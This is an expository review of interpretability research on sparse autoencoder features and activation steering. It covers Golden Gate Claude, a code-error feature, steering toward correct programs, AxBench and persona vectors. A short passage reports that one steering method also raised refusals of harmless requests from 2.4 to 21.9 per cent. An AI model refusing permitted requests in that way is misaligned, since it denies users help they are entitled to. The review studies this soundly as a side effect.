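Templeton's team trained three dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on activations from the middle of the model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. About 65 per cent of the features in the largest dictionary were "dead", meaning never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

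### From a feature to the Golden Gate Bridge

Researchers cannot name millions of features by reading the strongest examples of each, so they have another language model write the descriptions. They can then check a description by having a model use it to predict where the feature will be active in new text.

One feature in the largest dictionary activated most strongly on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responded to descriptions of the bridge in other languages and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder had learned only from text. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate about 1,000 of the feature's activations from 0 (irrelevant to the bridge) to 3 (a clean match), and the strong activations rated highly.

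They then clamped the feature, which means fixing its strength at a chosen value s while the model runs. In effect,

a becomes a + (s − fᵢ)dᵢ

On a token where the feature is inactive, fᵢ is zero, so clamping is the same as adding a steering vector with coefficient s. When the Golden Gate Bridge feature was clamped at ten times its highest value in ordinary text, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. In May 2024 Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version of the model with this feature turned up, known as Golden Gate Claude. In a similar demonstration, the researchers clamped a feature for transport infrastructure at five times its maximum and asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street. The model advised walking across the bridge instead of answering "walk".

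These demonstrations show that the features causally affect the model's output. Like the use of Seaborn, a mention of a bridge is also easier to check than correctness, because anyone can see it in the words of the answer.

### A feature for errors in code

The same study contains the best-known candidate for a code-quality feature. Templeton and colleagues found it in their smallest dictionary, using a two-line Python function that should add two numbers, `left` and `right`, but misspells the second as `rihgt`. The feature was active almost continuously from the misspelling onwards. It also responded to the same mistake in C and Scheme code, but not in an English sentence with directions to "turn rihgt". In other code it responded to division by zero, array overflows, adding a string to a number and writing to an invalid memory address. The researchers concluded that it represents a broad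 variety of errors in code, and suspected that many other features represent other kinds of error.

To test its effect, they gave the model transcripts of Python sessions, which the model continues by predicting what Python would print. They ran three demonstrations:

- The function was sound and the feature was clamped at 3 times its maximum. The model invented an error message according to which Python cannot add the integers 1 and 2.
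- The function contained the misspelling and the feature was clamped at −5 times its maximum. The model printed 3, the answer the function would have given without the bug.
- The set-up was the same, but the prompt ended with `>>>`, the sign that Python is ready for a new line of code. The model rewrote the function with the correct spelling, then printed 3.

Only the third result resembles turning up code quality, and the researchers call it "somewhat delicate" because it depends on the details of the prompt. In the other two, clamping the feature made the model's prediction worse. Turning it up made the model predict an error when Python added 1 and 2, and turning it down made the model overlook a bug, a reference to a variable that didn't exist. The feature seems to control whether the model expects an error message.

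All three demonstrations use one tiny function and one misspelling. They include no pass rate on a set of tasks, no random feature as a control and no count of correct programs that clamping damages. The encoder also can't produce a negative strength, so clamping a feature at −5 times its maximum puts the model in a state that the dictionary wasn't trained to describe.

The feature may also miss faults that don't stop a program from running. The texts that activate it most strongly include a function named `thisFunctionCrashes`, a call to `hahahaICrash()` and a module named `notAValidPythonModule`, all written to fail. Nearly all the errors that the researchers list would also stop a program with an error message. The program in Ribeiro and colleagues' example adds up the wrong numbers but runs without an error message. Tests are meant to catch this kind of fault, and none of the examples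 show that the feature responds to it.

Another feature from the same dictionary comes closer to representing what a program does. It is active on the names of functions that add numbers, regardless of what the functions are called. If `bar` calls `foo` and `foo` performs an addition, the feature is active on `bar` as well, but not if `bar` calls a function that multiplies. When this feature was clamped at 5 times its maximum, the model gave 3 as the return value of a function that multiplies 1 by 2. So the model represents the operation a function carries out. Code is correct when that operation matches the one the task asks for, and a separate feature for each operation doesn't represent whether the two match.

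### What the weaker activations mean

A label written from the strongest activations may not fit the weaker ones, which are typically far more common. In Templeton and colleagues' ratings, weaker activations matched their labels less well. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks, which are a related subject, but the transport feature was weakly active on instructions about which through-holes to use for particular mechanical parts.

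The researchers suggest that a weak activation might reflect low confidence that the concept is present, or that the concept might blend into related ones. The autoencoder may also have separated the features imperfectly, or the label may be slightly wrong in a way that only shows at low strengths. They are not very worried, because the strongest activations have the most influence on what the model writes, and because setting very weak activations to zero barely worsens the autoencoder's reconstruction.

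A feature's label fits best at very high activations, so it is reasonable to rely on the label when clamping the feature to a very high value. The label is less helpful for detecting errors with the code-error feature, because most of the activations a detector encounters would be moderate. It also doesn't help much with ablation, because removing a feature also removes its weak activations and whatever the model was using them for.

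### Coffee and coffins

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) repeated the main steps of the Anthropic study on an open model, Llama-3.1-8B, using public autoencoders with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. It reproduced the basic results. A feature in layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and responded more strongly to sentences more closely related to coffee. Without steering, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but it wrote about coffee when the feature was turned up.

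Other features did not match their labels. One in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the researchers turned it down and gave the model a prompt about a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used related words such as "casket". A feature for "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" also responded to photographic exposure. One described as "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active after "cup of", even when the cup contained poison. A supposed climate change feature was active on more than 96 per cent of all tokens.

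Ronge and colleagues found over 150 features whose labels mention coffee, five of them in layer 18. For each of these five, they chose ten terms that fit its label, such as "Urban roast bar" for the one about cafés. In three of the five sets, a feature other than the intended one responded most strongly. A researcher who searches a dictionary for "code error" could likewise find several near-duplicates and be unable to tell from their labels which one steers best.

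The results also depended on the strength and layer of the steering. With a tennis feature at a coefficient of 1, the model's favorite sport changed from baseball to soccer, and it became tennis only at 2. With a feature for coffee's effects on health, the model mentioned coffee at 5 and hot tea at 6, and its grammar was faulty at 8. Steering in early layers tended to make the output chaotic, while steering in late layers had little effect.

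Ronge and colleagues present these cases as warnings rather than estimates of how often features fail, and say they lacked the resources for a representative sample. Their dictionaries are also about a thousand times smaller than Anthropic's largest, which could explain some of the coarse features. Their steering results use a fixed random seed and short continuations of 70 tokens, so a switch from baseball to soccer may be partly due to chance. The mismatch between labels and effects is more robust, since it appeared in several features and in both reading and steering. Anthropic's later test on social bias led to a similar warning. For code, this means that a feature called "correct" or "error" needs testing on programs before its name counts as evidence.

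### Steering towards correct programs

Tahimic and Cheng ran such a test in 2025, in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*. They used Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters, the MBPP exercises, and Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoders for that model. The autoencoders had been trained on general text, so their features were learned without contrast pairs. Selecting features still required labels, because the researchers compared each feature's activity on programs that passed their tests with its activity on programs that failed.

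They used a t-statistic to find features that predict correctness. It divides the difference between the two average strengths by the uncertainty of that difference. To find features for steering, they used a separation score, which measures how distinctly a feature prefers one class.

Turning up the best "correct" feature repaired 4.04 per cent of wrong programs and broke 14.66 per cent of right ones. The repair rate is statistically significant, so the repairs are unlikely to be due to chance. But whether steering helps overall depends on how many programs are wrong to begin with, because the two percentages apply to different groups.

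If w is the share of programs that start out wrong, steering everything helps only when

0.0404w > 0.1466(1 − w)

which requires w to be greater than 0.784. For 1,000 tasks, the two rates give these numbers:

| Wrong before steering | Repaired | Broken | Change in working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20 | 73 | −53 |
| 700 | 28 | 44 | −16 |
| 784 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| 900 | 36 | 15 | +22 |

(This table is arithmetic from the two published rates, not a result of the study. It assumes that the rates stay the same as the share of wrong programs changes, which is doubtful, since a model that fails 90 per cent of its tasks is probably facing harder ones.)

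Gemma-2-2B passed 29.9 per cent of the MBPP tasks without steering, and steering every program would lower that to about 28.3 per cent. The same feature repaired 2.93 per cent of wrong programs in the version Google had trained further to follow instructions, which also wrote fewer wrong programs without steering. A better model writes more working programs that steering can break, so a feature with this balance of repairs and damage becomes less useful as models improve.

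The ICML study of Qwen2.5-Coder reported much larger gains with contrast vectors but did not give the number of broken programs, so the two results are hard to compare.

### An error detector that flags almost everything

Tahimic and Cheng had more success with prediction, at least by their own measure. Feature 5441 in layer 19, which tends to be stronger on incorrect programs, detected them with an F1 score of 0.821. F1 combines two numbers. Precision is the share of flagged programs that really are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong programs that the detector flags:

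F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 does not count correct programs that a detector leaves unflagged, so a rule that flags every program scores well when most programs are wrong. With 70.1 per cent wrong, this rule has a precision of 0.701, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.824, slightly better than the feature's 0.821. For the instruction-trained model, 61.6 per cent of programs were wrong, and the rule would score 0.762, while the feature scored 0.772.

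These baselines are also calculated from the published pass rates, and they assume that the programs used to test the detector had the same share of failures as MBPP overall. The detector's precision and recall allow a partial check of this assumption. They imply that at most about 71 per cent of the programs were wrong, because with a higher share there would be more false alarms than correct programs. A share of 70 per cent is just below this limit, and it would mean that the detector flagged more than nine in ten of the correct programs. If the researchers instead tested it on an even mixture of right and wrong programs, the same F1 would be a real improvement on always answering "wrong", which would score only 0.667.

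The feature may still contain useful information. A cut-off chosen to maximize F1 can easily flag nearly everything, and a stricter one might separate the programs better. The AUC would show whether it does, and it doesn't depend on the share of wrong programs.

The same effect could explain why F1 was higher at high temperature, where a model chooses its tokens more randomly. More randomness usually produces more broken programs, and the blind rule's F1 rises as failures become more common, from 0.82 when 70 per cent of programs are wrong to 0.89 at 80 per cent and 0.95 at 90 per cent. A higher F1 is therefore a sign of better detection only if it rises by more than this baseline does.

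The detector's weakness matters because the researchers propose steering only when it predicts an error, to protect programs that are already correct. On 1,000 tasks with 700 wrong, steering every program would lose 16 correct programs overall, while steering with a perfect detector would gain 28. Even a detector that catches every wrong program must leave at least 36 per cent of the correct ones unflagged for steering to fix more programs than it breaks. If it flags more than nine in ten of the correct ones, selective steering would be almost the same as steering everything.

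One advantage of a feature over an ordinary probe with the same accuracy is that it can be easier to interpret. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* (2025) argues that sparse features let people see what contributed to a warning, whereas other classifiers are opaque. As the coffee features show, this depends on the features being labelled correctly.

### Removing a feature

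Tahimic and Cheng also removed features permanently. Instead of changing activations while the model ran, they changed the model's parameters so that no layer could write along the feature's direction any more. For a direction d of length one, every matrix W that writes to the residual stream becomes

W′ = W − d(dᵀW)

which subtracts the part of its output that lies along d. After they removed the "correct" direction in this way, the model failed on 83.6 per cent of the tasks it had previously solved. Removing control features cost it 19.0 per cent.

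The large difference shows that the model's programs depend far more on this direction than on the controls. It doesn't show that the direction represents correctness. The model might need it to write code at all, for instance to keep track of indentation, start a function properly or recognize that the prompt calls for Python. Losing any of these abilities would make most correct programs fail. Even in the controls, removing an unrelated feature broke nearly one in five programs, which shows how fragile programs are.

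Steering in the opposite direction, by turning the feature up, broke more programs than it repaired at the model's normal failure rate. If the feature's strength set the degree of correctness, turning it up should mostly help. The result therefore gives some reason to prefer the second explanation, that ordinary code-writing requires the feature in the right amount. Similarly, in the diffusion models that Miglani and colleagues studied, subtracting the correctness vector did great damage, while adding it brought no gain.

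Counting how many of the newly failing programs still compile would help settle the question. A model that has lost only correctness should write plausible programs that behave wrongly, whereas a model that can no longer write Python would produce syntax errors. It would also help to measure how much the removal harms tasks other than coding, compared with removing a control feature in the same way.

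The researchers also tried to improve the model by removing a direction associated with incorrect code. This repaired 2.2 per cent of the wrong programs, but removing control features repaired 5.5 per cent. They conclude that they failed to find an effective direction for incorrectness. The control figure is also higher than the 4.04 per cent repaired by steering towards "correct". The comparison is rough because the interventions differ, but it suggests that a few wrong programs become right after almost any disturbance, perhaps because the model makes another attempt. Feature 5441 may respond to errors without causing them, in which case suppressing it would not prevent them.

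Tahimic and Cheng also found that successful programs depended more on the model's attention to the test cases in MBPP prompts than to the task description. A test case shows the function's name and the form of its inputs and outputs, and a program that gets those wrong fails even if its algorithm is right. They therefore recommend giving a model test examples instead of a longer description. This requires no access to the model's activations.

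A single feature may not capture correctness if correctness depends on how several parts of a computation fit together. *CodeCircuit* (2026) uses attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another as the model produces an output. It reports that the structure of these graphs reflects whether code is correct, in several programming languages, and that changing particular nodes can repair the model's internal logic. Each repair is specific to one program's graph, so it is closer to debugging that program than to adjusting correctness in general.

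### Choosing features by their results

A researcher can also ignore the features' labels and look for features that are active when the model succeeds. *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026) does this with Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. It records the strength of every feature on the tokens the model generates, calculates how each feature's strength correlates with whether the answer was right, and keeps the features with the highest positive correlation. It then steers the model by adding these features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's average strength on right answers.

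The simplest version adds one feature, and a larger one adds the best feature from every layer. A third version tests each feature in the larger set on separate validation data and keeps only those that improve the results. This test helps because a feature can correlate with success without contributing to it.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the version with one feature per layer raised Gemma's score from 52.2 to 55.5 per cent, while fine-tuning on the same task reached 55.8 per cent. Cho and his co-authors also report the side-effect ratio, the share of changed answers that went from right to wrong. It was 0.21 for steering, with 182 answers broken and 697 repaired, and 0.41 for fine-tuning. Applying Tahimic and Cheng's rates to 1,000 tasks, with 700 initially wrong, gives a ratio of 0.61.

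Part of the gain on MMLU may come from answering in the right form. When the researchers forced the unsteered model to choose one of the letters A to D, it scored 55.4 per cent, compared with 56.3 per cent for steering in the same run. They respond that steering without any of the formatting features still reached 55.1 per cent on average, which keeps most of the improvement but is no better than forcing a letter.

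In their control experiments, which used randomly chosen features or shuffled the right and wrong labels, accuracy fell to about 6 per cent. They describe this as near chance, but guessing among four letters would give 25 per cent, so the model must often have stopped giving usable answers. The controls therefore show that arbitrary features at these strengths are destructive, but not how much better the selected features are than harmless ones.

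The largest effect was on refusals. The share of harmful requests that Gemma refused rose from 46.6 to 73.8 per cent, though this benchmark had only 108 samples and the results varied a lot between runs. In a test of different steering strengths, the share of harmless requests it refused also rose, from 2.4 per cent without steering to 21.9 per cent at the standard strength. At twice that strength, refusals of harmful requests fell to 7.5 per cent.

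Features that correlated with wrong answers were useless for steering. Subtracting one changed almost nothing, while subtracting one in every layer cut the score on a social bias test from 75.4 to 12.2 per cent. Cho and colleagues conclude that steering should amplify features that correlate with correct answers, not subtract those that correlate with wrong ones. Removing an "incorrect" direction also failed to repair programs. These results make the one function that Claude 3 Sonnet rewrote look more like an exception.

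Cho and his co-authors did not test steering on code. Their closest benchmark is GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems. Gemma scored 54.4 per cent on it without steering, 53.6 with one feature, 53.1 with the validated set and 40.3 with a feature in every layer. Steering with a feature in every layer made 326 correct answers wrong on average and corrected 42 wrong ones. The validated features made 61 answers wrong for every 46 they corrected, a ratio close to the one for code in Tahimic and Cheng's experiment. Researchers disagree about whether features generally steer better than simpler vectors. Features did worse in the AxBench comparison, but *Steering LLMs?* reports that they can do better. On GSM8K, the contrast vector did worse than any of the feature methods, making 722 correct answers wrong and correcting none.

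Cho and colleagues attribute the losses to the fixed push, because each step of a calculation may need a different one. They suggest letting the coefficients vary from token to token, so that a feature acts only at the few points where it matters. A program has many such points, and someone would first have to identify which features matter at each.

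## Tests of steering across many other concepts

If steering rarely makes code more correct, the reason could be the concept or the steering method. To find out which, researchers can apply one method to many concepts, or many methods to the same concepts. These studies mostly cover topics, opinions, formats and character traits, and all but two use models of 2 to 9 billion parameters.

### Social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet

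One exception is Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), a follow-up to the work that produced Golden Gate Claude. It covers 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political ideology, all from the largest dictionary. For each feature, the researchers tried nine coefficients between −20 and 20. They measured bias with opinion questions about abortion and immigration and with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions on nine kinds of social bias, such as age and gender. To check whether steering damaged the model, they ran two tests of knowledge, MMLU and the medical PubMedQA.

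The model kept most of its accuracy on the knowledge tests when the researchers steered any of the 29 features with a coefficient between −5 and 5. Outside that range, accuracy fell sharply, and in some cases the model became unusable. The researchers concede that multiple-choice tests measure only a narrow part of what a model does.

Within the usable range, many features had the effect their names suggest. The feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 per cent, and the one for left-wing ideologies lowered it by 47 per cent. Turning up a feature for "multiple perspectives and balance" reduced the age bias score by 17 per cent without lowering accuracy on BBQ, though the overall bias score fell by only about 3 per cent.

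Other effects would have been hard to guess. A feature called "gender bias awareness" increased gender bias by 10 per cent and age bias by 13 per cent. The anti-abortion feature changed the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 per cent, while the feature for immigration itself changed it by only 3.9 per cent.

Anthropic's researchers named the features after the texts that activate them, and they point out that a feature's effect on the output need not match those texts. Some of the surprises are probably noise, because the researchers sampled only ten answers per question and looked at a large number of combinations of feature and bias. Such side effects may not be unique to steering, since changing the prompt affected unrelated opinions about as much as steering did in a small preliminary trial.

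### AxBench: 500 concepts on equal terms

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made the first large comparison of steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning. They took their concepts from the public feature labels for Gemma Scope, the sparse autoencoders that Tahimic and Cheng used for code, with 500 labels sampled for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. Every concept was therefore the label of an existing autoencoder feature, which should have favored sparse autoencoders.

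For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that contain it. The examples without it were 72 responses that the Gemma model wrote to other instructions. The two groups therefore differ in author as well as concept, like the reference solutions and failed attempts in the correctness studies. For a concept in code, they also differ in subject, because most of the examples without the concept are ordinary prose.

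In the detection test, each method scored new passages, and Wu and colleagues calculated the AUC from the scores. Some passages were deliberately hard cases that used a related word in a different sense. For the concept of riverbanks, a hard case would be a passage about savings banks.

In the steering test, the model answered ten general instructions per concept while a method pushed it towards the concept. Another language model then graded each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether it contains the concept, whether it is relevant to the instruction, and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

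overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

If any grade is 0, the overall score is 0. An answer with grades of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. A fluent answer that is about the concept but ignores the question has grades of 2, 0 and 2, so it scores 0, although the ordinary average of its grades is 1.33. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 coefficients, chose the one that scored best on five of the instructions, and reported its score on the other five.

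The main results, averaged over the four layers, were:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning, smaller model only | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning of a few added parameters) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
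| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

For steering, another language model wrote a short prompt telling Gemma to include the concept. Prompting beat every other method on average, and its lead was larger on the bigger model. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, came closest to prompting among the methods that use a single direction. It learns a direction through training, both to detect the concept and to make responses that contain it more probable.

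The linear probe was one of the best methods for detecting concepts and one of the worst for steering, so Sadeghi and Becker's finding that detection and steering favor different directions extends beyond truthfulness and sentiment. Similarly, in the two rows for SAE features, choosing features by how well they detect the concept raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. A classifier that only counts words reached an AUC of 0.914, so a high AUC is also less impressive here than it looks.

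Wu and colleagues say that their benchmark's concept labels lean towards particular words and miss more abstract ideas, and that this partly explains the low scores of the SAE features. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) also criticizes the benchmark because its concepts are often very narrow and its test instructions are sampled at random instead of being designed for the concept.

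AxBench has a more basic limitation for code quality, because it measures whether a concept appears in a response. This suits topics such as baseball or the Golden Gate Bridge. One of its concepts is code that contains syntax errors, and a model scores higher for producing them. Correctness can't be inserted into an answer in the same way, because it depends on whether the program does what the task requires. AxBench can therefore show which methods are strong, but a method's score on it doesn't predict a gain in pass@1.

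### Replies and stronger methods

Two later papers argue that Wu and colleagues chose the wrong features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, gave each feature one score for how it responds to text and another for how it affects the model's output. Most features scored high on one or the other, and only a few on both. Keeping only features with a high output score nearly tripled the AxBench result for SAE features. SAE features then beat all other methods that act on activations in the later of the two layers tested, and reached about 91 per cent of the best method's score in the earlier one.

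*Steering LLMs?*, by Jørgensen and Hansen, gets better labels in a different way, by matching features to the tags that people gave their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. It keeps the 50 best matches per site. On several sites, these features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. The comparison favors the features, because Jørgensen and Hansen selected concepts for which a good feature exists, while AxBench started from a random list. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels and still beat feature steering. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and expect it to be more useful in research than in products.

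Other researchers have improved steering vectors. In the last section, Cho and colleagues suggested that the coefficient should vary from token to token. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) reached the same idea in *Steer Like the LLM* by studying how a prompt changes activations. They had a model write a response under an instruction to be sycophantic (to flatter the user), then fed it the same response without the instruction and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. The difference, which shows how far the instruction moved the activation at each token, was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. An ordinary steering vector pushes equally hard at every token.

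They therefore trained a small formula that sets the strength of the push from the activation itself:

a becomes a + α · max(0, w · a + b) · z

Here z is the steering vector, and w and b determine where it applies. If w · a + b is 3 at one token and −1 at the next, the vector acts with strength 3α at the first and not at all at the second. Training adjusts z, w and b so that the steered activations match those that a successful prompt produces. The strongest version does this at every layer.

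On the AxBench concepts for layer 20, this version scored 0.871 in the smaller Gemma model and 1.120 in the larger one, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. HyperSteer, a method in which a second network computes the vector from a description of the concept, had already scored slightly higher than prompting, with 0.742 and 1.091. Difference in means scored 0.178 and 0.322. Prompting is therefore no longer the best method by AxBench's own measure. But Heyman and Vandeputte report that their gain came from expressing the concept more strongly, and that the smaller model's answers became noticeably less relevant.

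### Counting the side effects

AxBench counts only two side effects, irrelevance and poor fluency. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, repeated the comparison with 23 methods and measured many more side effects, including changes in knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, social bias, truthfulness and refusal of harmful requests. They used the same two Gemma models and again tested 500 concepts. This time, one language model wrote both texts in each contrast pair in response to the same instruction, which removes the differences in author and subject.

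For each method, they plotted the strength of the concept against damage, measured as the average decline in eleven scores, with each decline expressed as a share of that score's range. In both models, no method that acts on activations expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt without also doing more damage. Heyman and Vandeputte's method raised the concept grade by 1.20 points in one model and 1.30 in the other, with average damage of 0.11 and 0.12.

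A more detailed comparison on 50 concepts in the smaller model shows where the damage occurs. Changes are in points on the 0-to-2 scale. The last column shows how much of the overall improvement remained when the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Improvement kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
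| Prompt tailored to the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| Standard one-line prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 98% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's method | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

Difference in means, the method used in most of the code experiments, lost nearly as much in relevance and fluency as it gained in expressing the concept, so badly matched examples don't fully explain its poor result in AxBench. But it needed only a few examples to reach a large part of its full effect, while Heyman and Vandeputte's method needed many more.

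Steering may still be better than prompting for some purposes. A prompt has no coefficient to raise, so a user who wants more of the concept than the prompt provides may accept the extra damage from steering. The average also gives a loss in mathematics the same weight as a change in bias, and the methods ranked differently on different measures. Weak steering sometimes improved scores unrelated to the concept, and reversing the vector removed or reversed the improvement. Similarly, a security vector in Llama-3.1 made more programs work.

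Which method works best also depends on the kind of concept. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) introduces a method that beat difference in means on AxBench by 0.36 to 0.47 points but lost to prompting. On tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion, the method beat prompting in all three models. The paper's explanation is that explicit instructions work particularly well for topics.

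In the newer results, SAE features no longer rank near the bottom of AxBench when selected by their effect on the output, and trained vectors can now score higher than prompting on AxBench's own metric. Plain difference in means is still far behind both, and prompting still has the best balance of effect and damage for the kind of concept AxBench tests, at least in these two small models.

### Concepts that only seemed impossible to steer

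In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) tested steering on 512 concepts in five groups: fears, places a person loves, personas, academic experts and moods. To find the vector for fear of marriage, they asked Llama-3.1-8B to comment on general statements such as "Life is what you make of it". Half of the prompts first told the model to play someone who is afraid of marriage.

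Every prompt ended with the same four tokens, which mark the start of the model's reply: an opening marker, the word "assistant", a closing marker and a line break. Researchers usually take the activation at one of the last tokens. Davarmanesh and colleagues kept the model, prompts and algorithm the same and changed only which of the four tokens they took the activation from. The table gives the percentage of concepts they could steer using each token.

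| Token | Fears | Loved places | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5 | 76.7 | 46.4 | 36.3 | 72.5 | 61.3 |
| "assistant" | 9.3 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 13.5 | 78.8 | 26.6 |
| Closing marker | 10.3 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 54.7 | 99.0 | 49.3 |
| Line break | 12.1 | 23.3 | 33.4 | 33.9 | 96.9 | 39.9 |
| Chosen by attention | 72.7 | 77.9 | 62.7 | 78.6 | 99.0 | 78.2 |

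An earlier study used the closing marker throughout. Results from that marker alone would suggest that Llama can be steered toward almost any mood but hardly any fear. With the opening marker, steering works for about three quarters of the fears.

The last row shows the remedy from Davarmanesh and colleagues, which uses the model's attention weights, a measure of how much each token draws on each earlier one. At every layer, they picked the token that drew most on the instruction to play a role. Most of the improvement comes from not using a bad token, since picking the best fixed token for each group would already give an average of 73.5 per cent.

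They then replaced the yes-or-no labels in the training data with a measure of the model's attention to the instruction in each example, because an instruction to play someone afraid of snakes matters more for a question about one's greatest fear than for one about the color of the sky. With these labels and a test to choose which layers to steer, steering worked for about 95 per cent of the 512 concepts. They report that the new labels also helped in Llama-3.3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters and is the largest open model in any of these comparisons.

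A failed steering experiment is therefore weak evidence that a concept cannot be steered, because it tests only one vector, derived from one token, layer and algorithm. Miglani and colleagues' correctness vector only did harm, but a different combination might produce one that helps. A negative result would be more convincing if the same method steered other concepts in the same model, and if steering still failed after the researchers had varied the token, layer and algorithm.

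If enough recipes are tried, one will seem to work by chance, so the chosen recipe needs a test on fresh tasks. The study's 95 per cent success rate measures only whether the responses express the concept, so some of those successes may come with the kind of damage that Yang and colleagues measured. All 512 concepts are roles that the model can already play when asked. The method starts from an instruction that activates the concept, and no instruction reliably does that for correctness.

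### Format, length and forbidden words

Some instructions concern properties that a short script can check, so they resemble code more than moods do. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) studied three kinds: the format of an answer, its length, and words it must include or avoid. They tested four models: Phi-3 Mini, Mistral 7B and the two Gemma models.

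For the format instruction "use JSON", a standard way of writing structured data, they ran each request with and without the instruction and recorded the activation at the last token. The difference in means, rescaled to length one, gives a direction u. They didn't use a fixed coefficient. At each token they calculated

c = m − a · u

where m is the average of a · u on prompts that contain the instruction. If m is 8 and the current activation has a value of 3 along u, they add 5u. If it already has a value of 7, they add only u. The push therefore stops at the level that a real instruction would produce.

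When the prompt contained no format instruction, the models met the format by accident about 10 per cent of the time. Steering raised this to about 30 per cent. Writing the instruction in the prompt works much better. In Heyman and Vandeputte's rerun of the experiment, written instructions succeeded in 62 to 86 per cent of cases and steering vectors alone in 20 to 39 per cent.

When Heyman and Vandeputte combined the written instruction with a single-layer version of their method, the rate rose from 72.5 to 89.8 per cent in Phi-3 and from 61.8 to 85.5 per cent in Mistral. Coherence, which another language model graded out of 100, fell from 84.6 to 82.2 in Phi-3 and from 81.5 to 75.5 in Mistral.

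Stolfo and colleagues' vector hardly helped when the instruction was to end with a particular sentence, which differed from prompt to prompt. This is probably because the vector averages over all the different sentences and so doesn't contain any one of them. Miglani and colleagues gave the same explanation for why an average over many bugs doesn't repair any of them.

A vector for "do not use this word" had the opposite effect. The researchers compared it with the model's stored vectors for tokens and found that it promoted the forbidden word, presumably because the instruction mentions it. They fixed this by computing a vector for *including* the word and subtracting it. A vector built from the instruction "avoid security flaws" could promote security flaws for the same reason.

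Length gave the clearest example of a graded effect. Stolfo and colleagues computed a vector from requests for brief answers and added it with increasing coefficients. For one request, to write a movie plot, Phi-3's answers had these lengths:

| Coefficient | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 324 | 228 | 203 | 81 | 23 |

The distribution over 50 requests shifted in the same way. With a coefficient of 20, the model also stayed within the limit more often when the prompt set an explicit one of one to five sentences. Length is well suited to steering because the model can stop or continue at every token, so a slightly higher probability of stopping shortens almost any text.

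Vectors from the versions of Gemma trained to follow instructions also worked in the versions without that training. In the smaller model, they worked better than vectors from the untrained version itself. Steering slightly lowered the quality of the answers, as rated by GPT-4o, by roughly as much as putting the instruction in the prompt did. In a few cases the steered models repeated themselves or wrote nonsense.

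### Character traits

In 2025 Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors for traits such as flattery, which affect what a model says and not just how it formats the text. For each trait, an automated procedure generates 20 questions for extracting the vector, 20 for testing it, five instructions that encourage the trait, and five that discourage it. The model answers every extraction question ten times under each instruction, and a language model removes answers that are incoherent or don't match the instruction. The vector is the difference between the model's mean activations on the remaining answers that show the trait and on those that don't.

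A developer can use the vector to monitor a model for signs that it is developing a trait, such as sycophancy, or to strengthen or suppress that trait by steering.

Heyman and Vandeputte retested the steering with three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts. A strong push can always produce more of a trait if nobody minds what happens to the text. They therefore adjusted the coefficient until the steered answers were as coherent as those from a prompt, and only then compared the traits. The scores are out of 100:

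| Model | Prompt | Difference in means | Strength set per token, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 91.5 | 28.9 | 92.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.7 | 30.2 | 96.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.6 | 34.8 | 83.9 |

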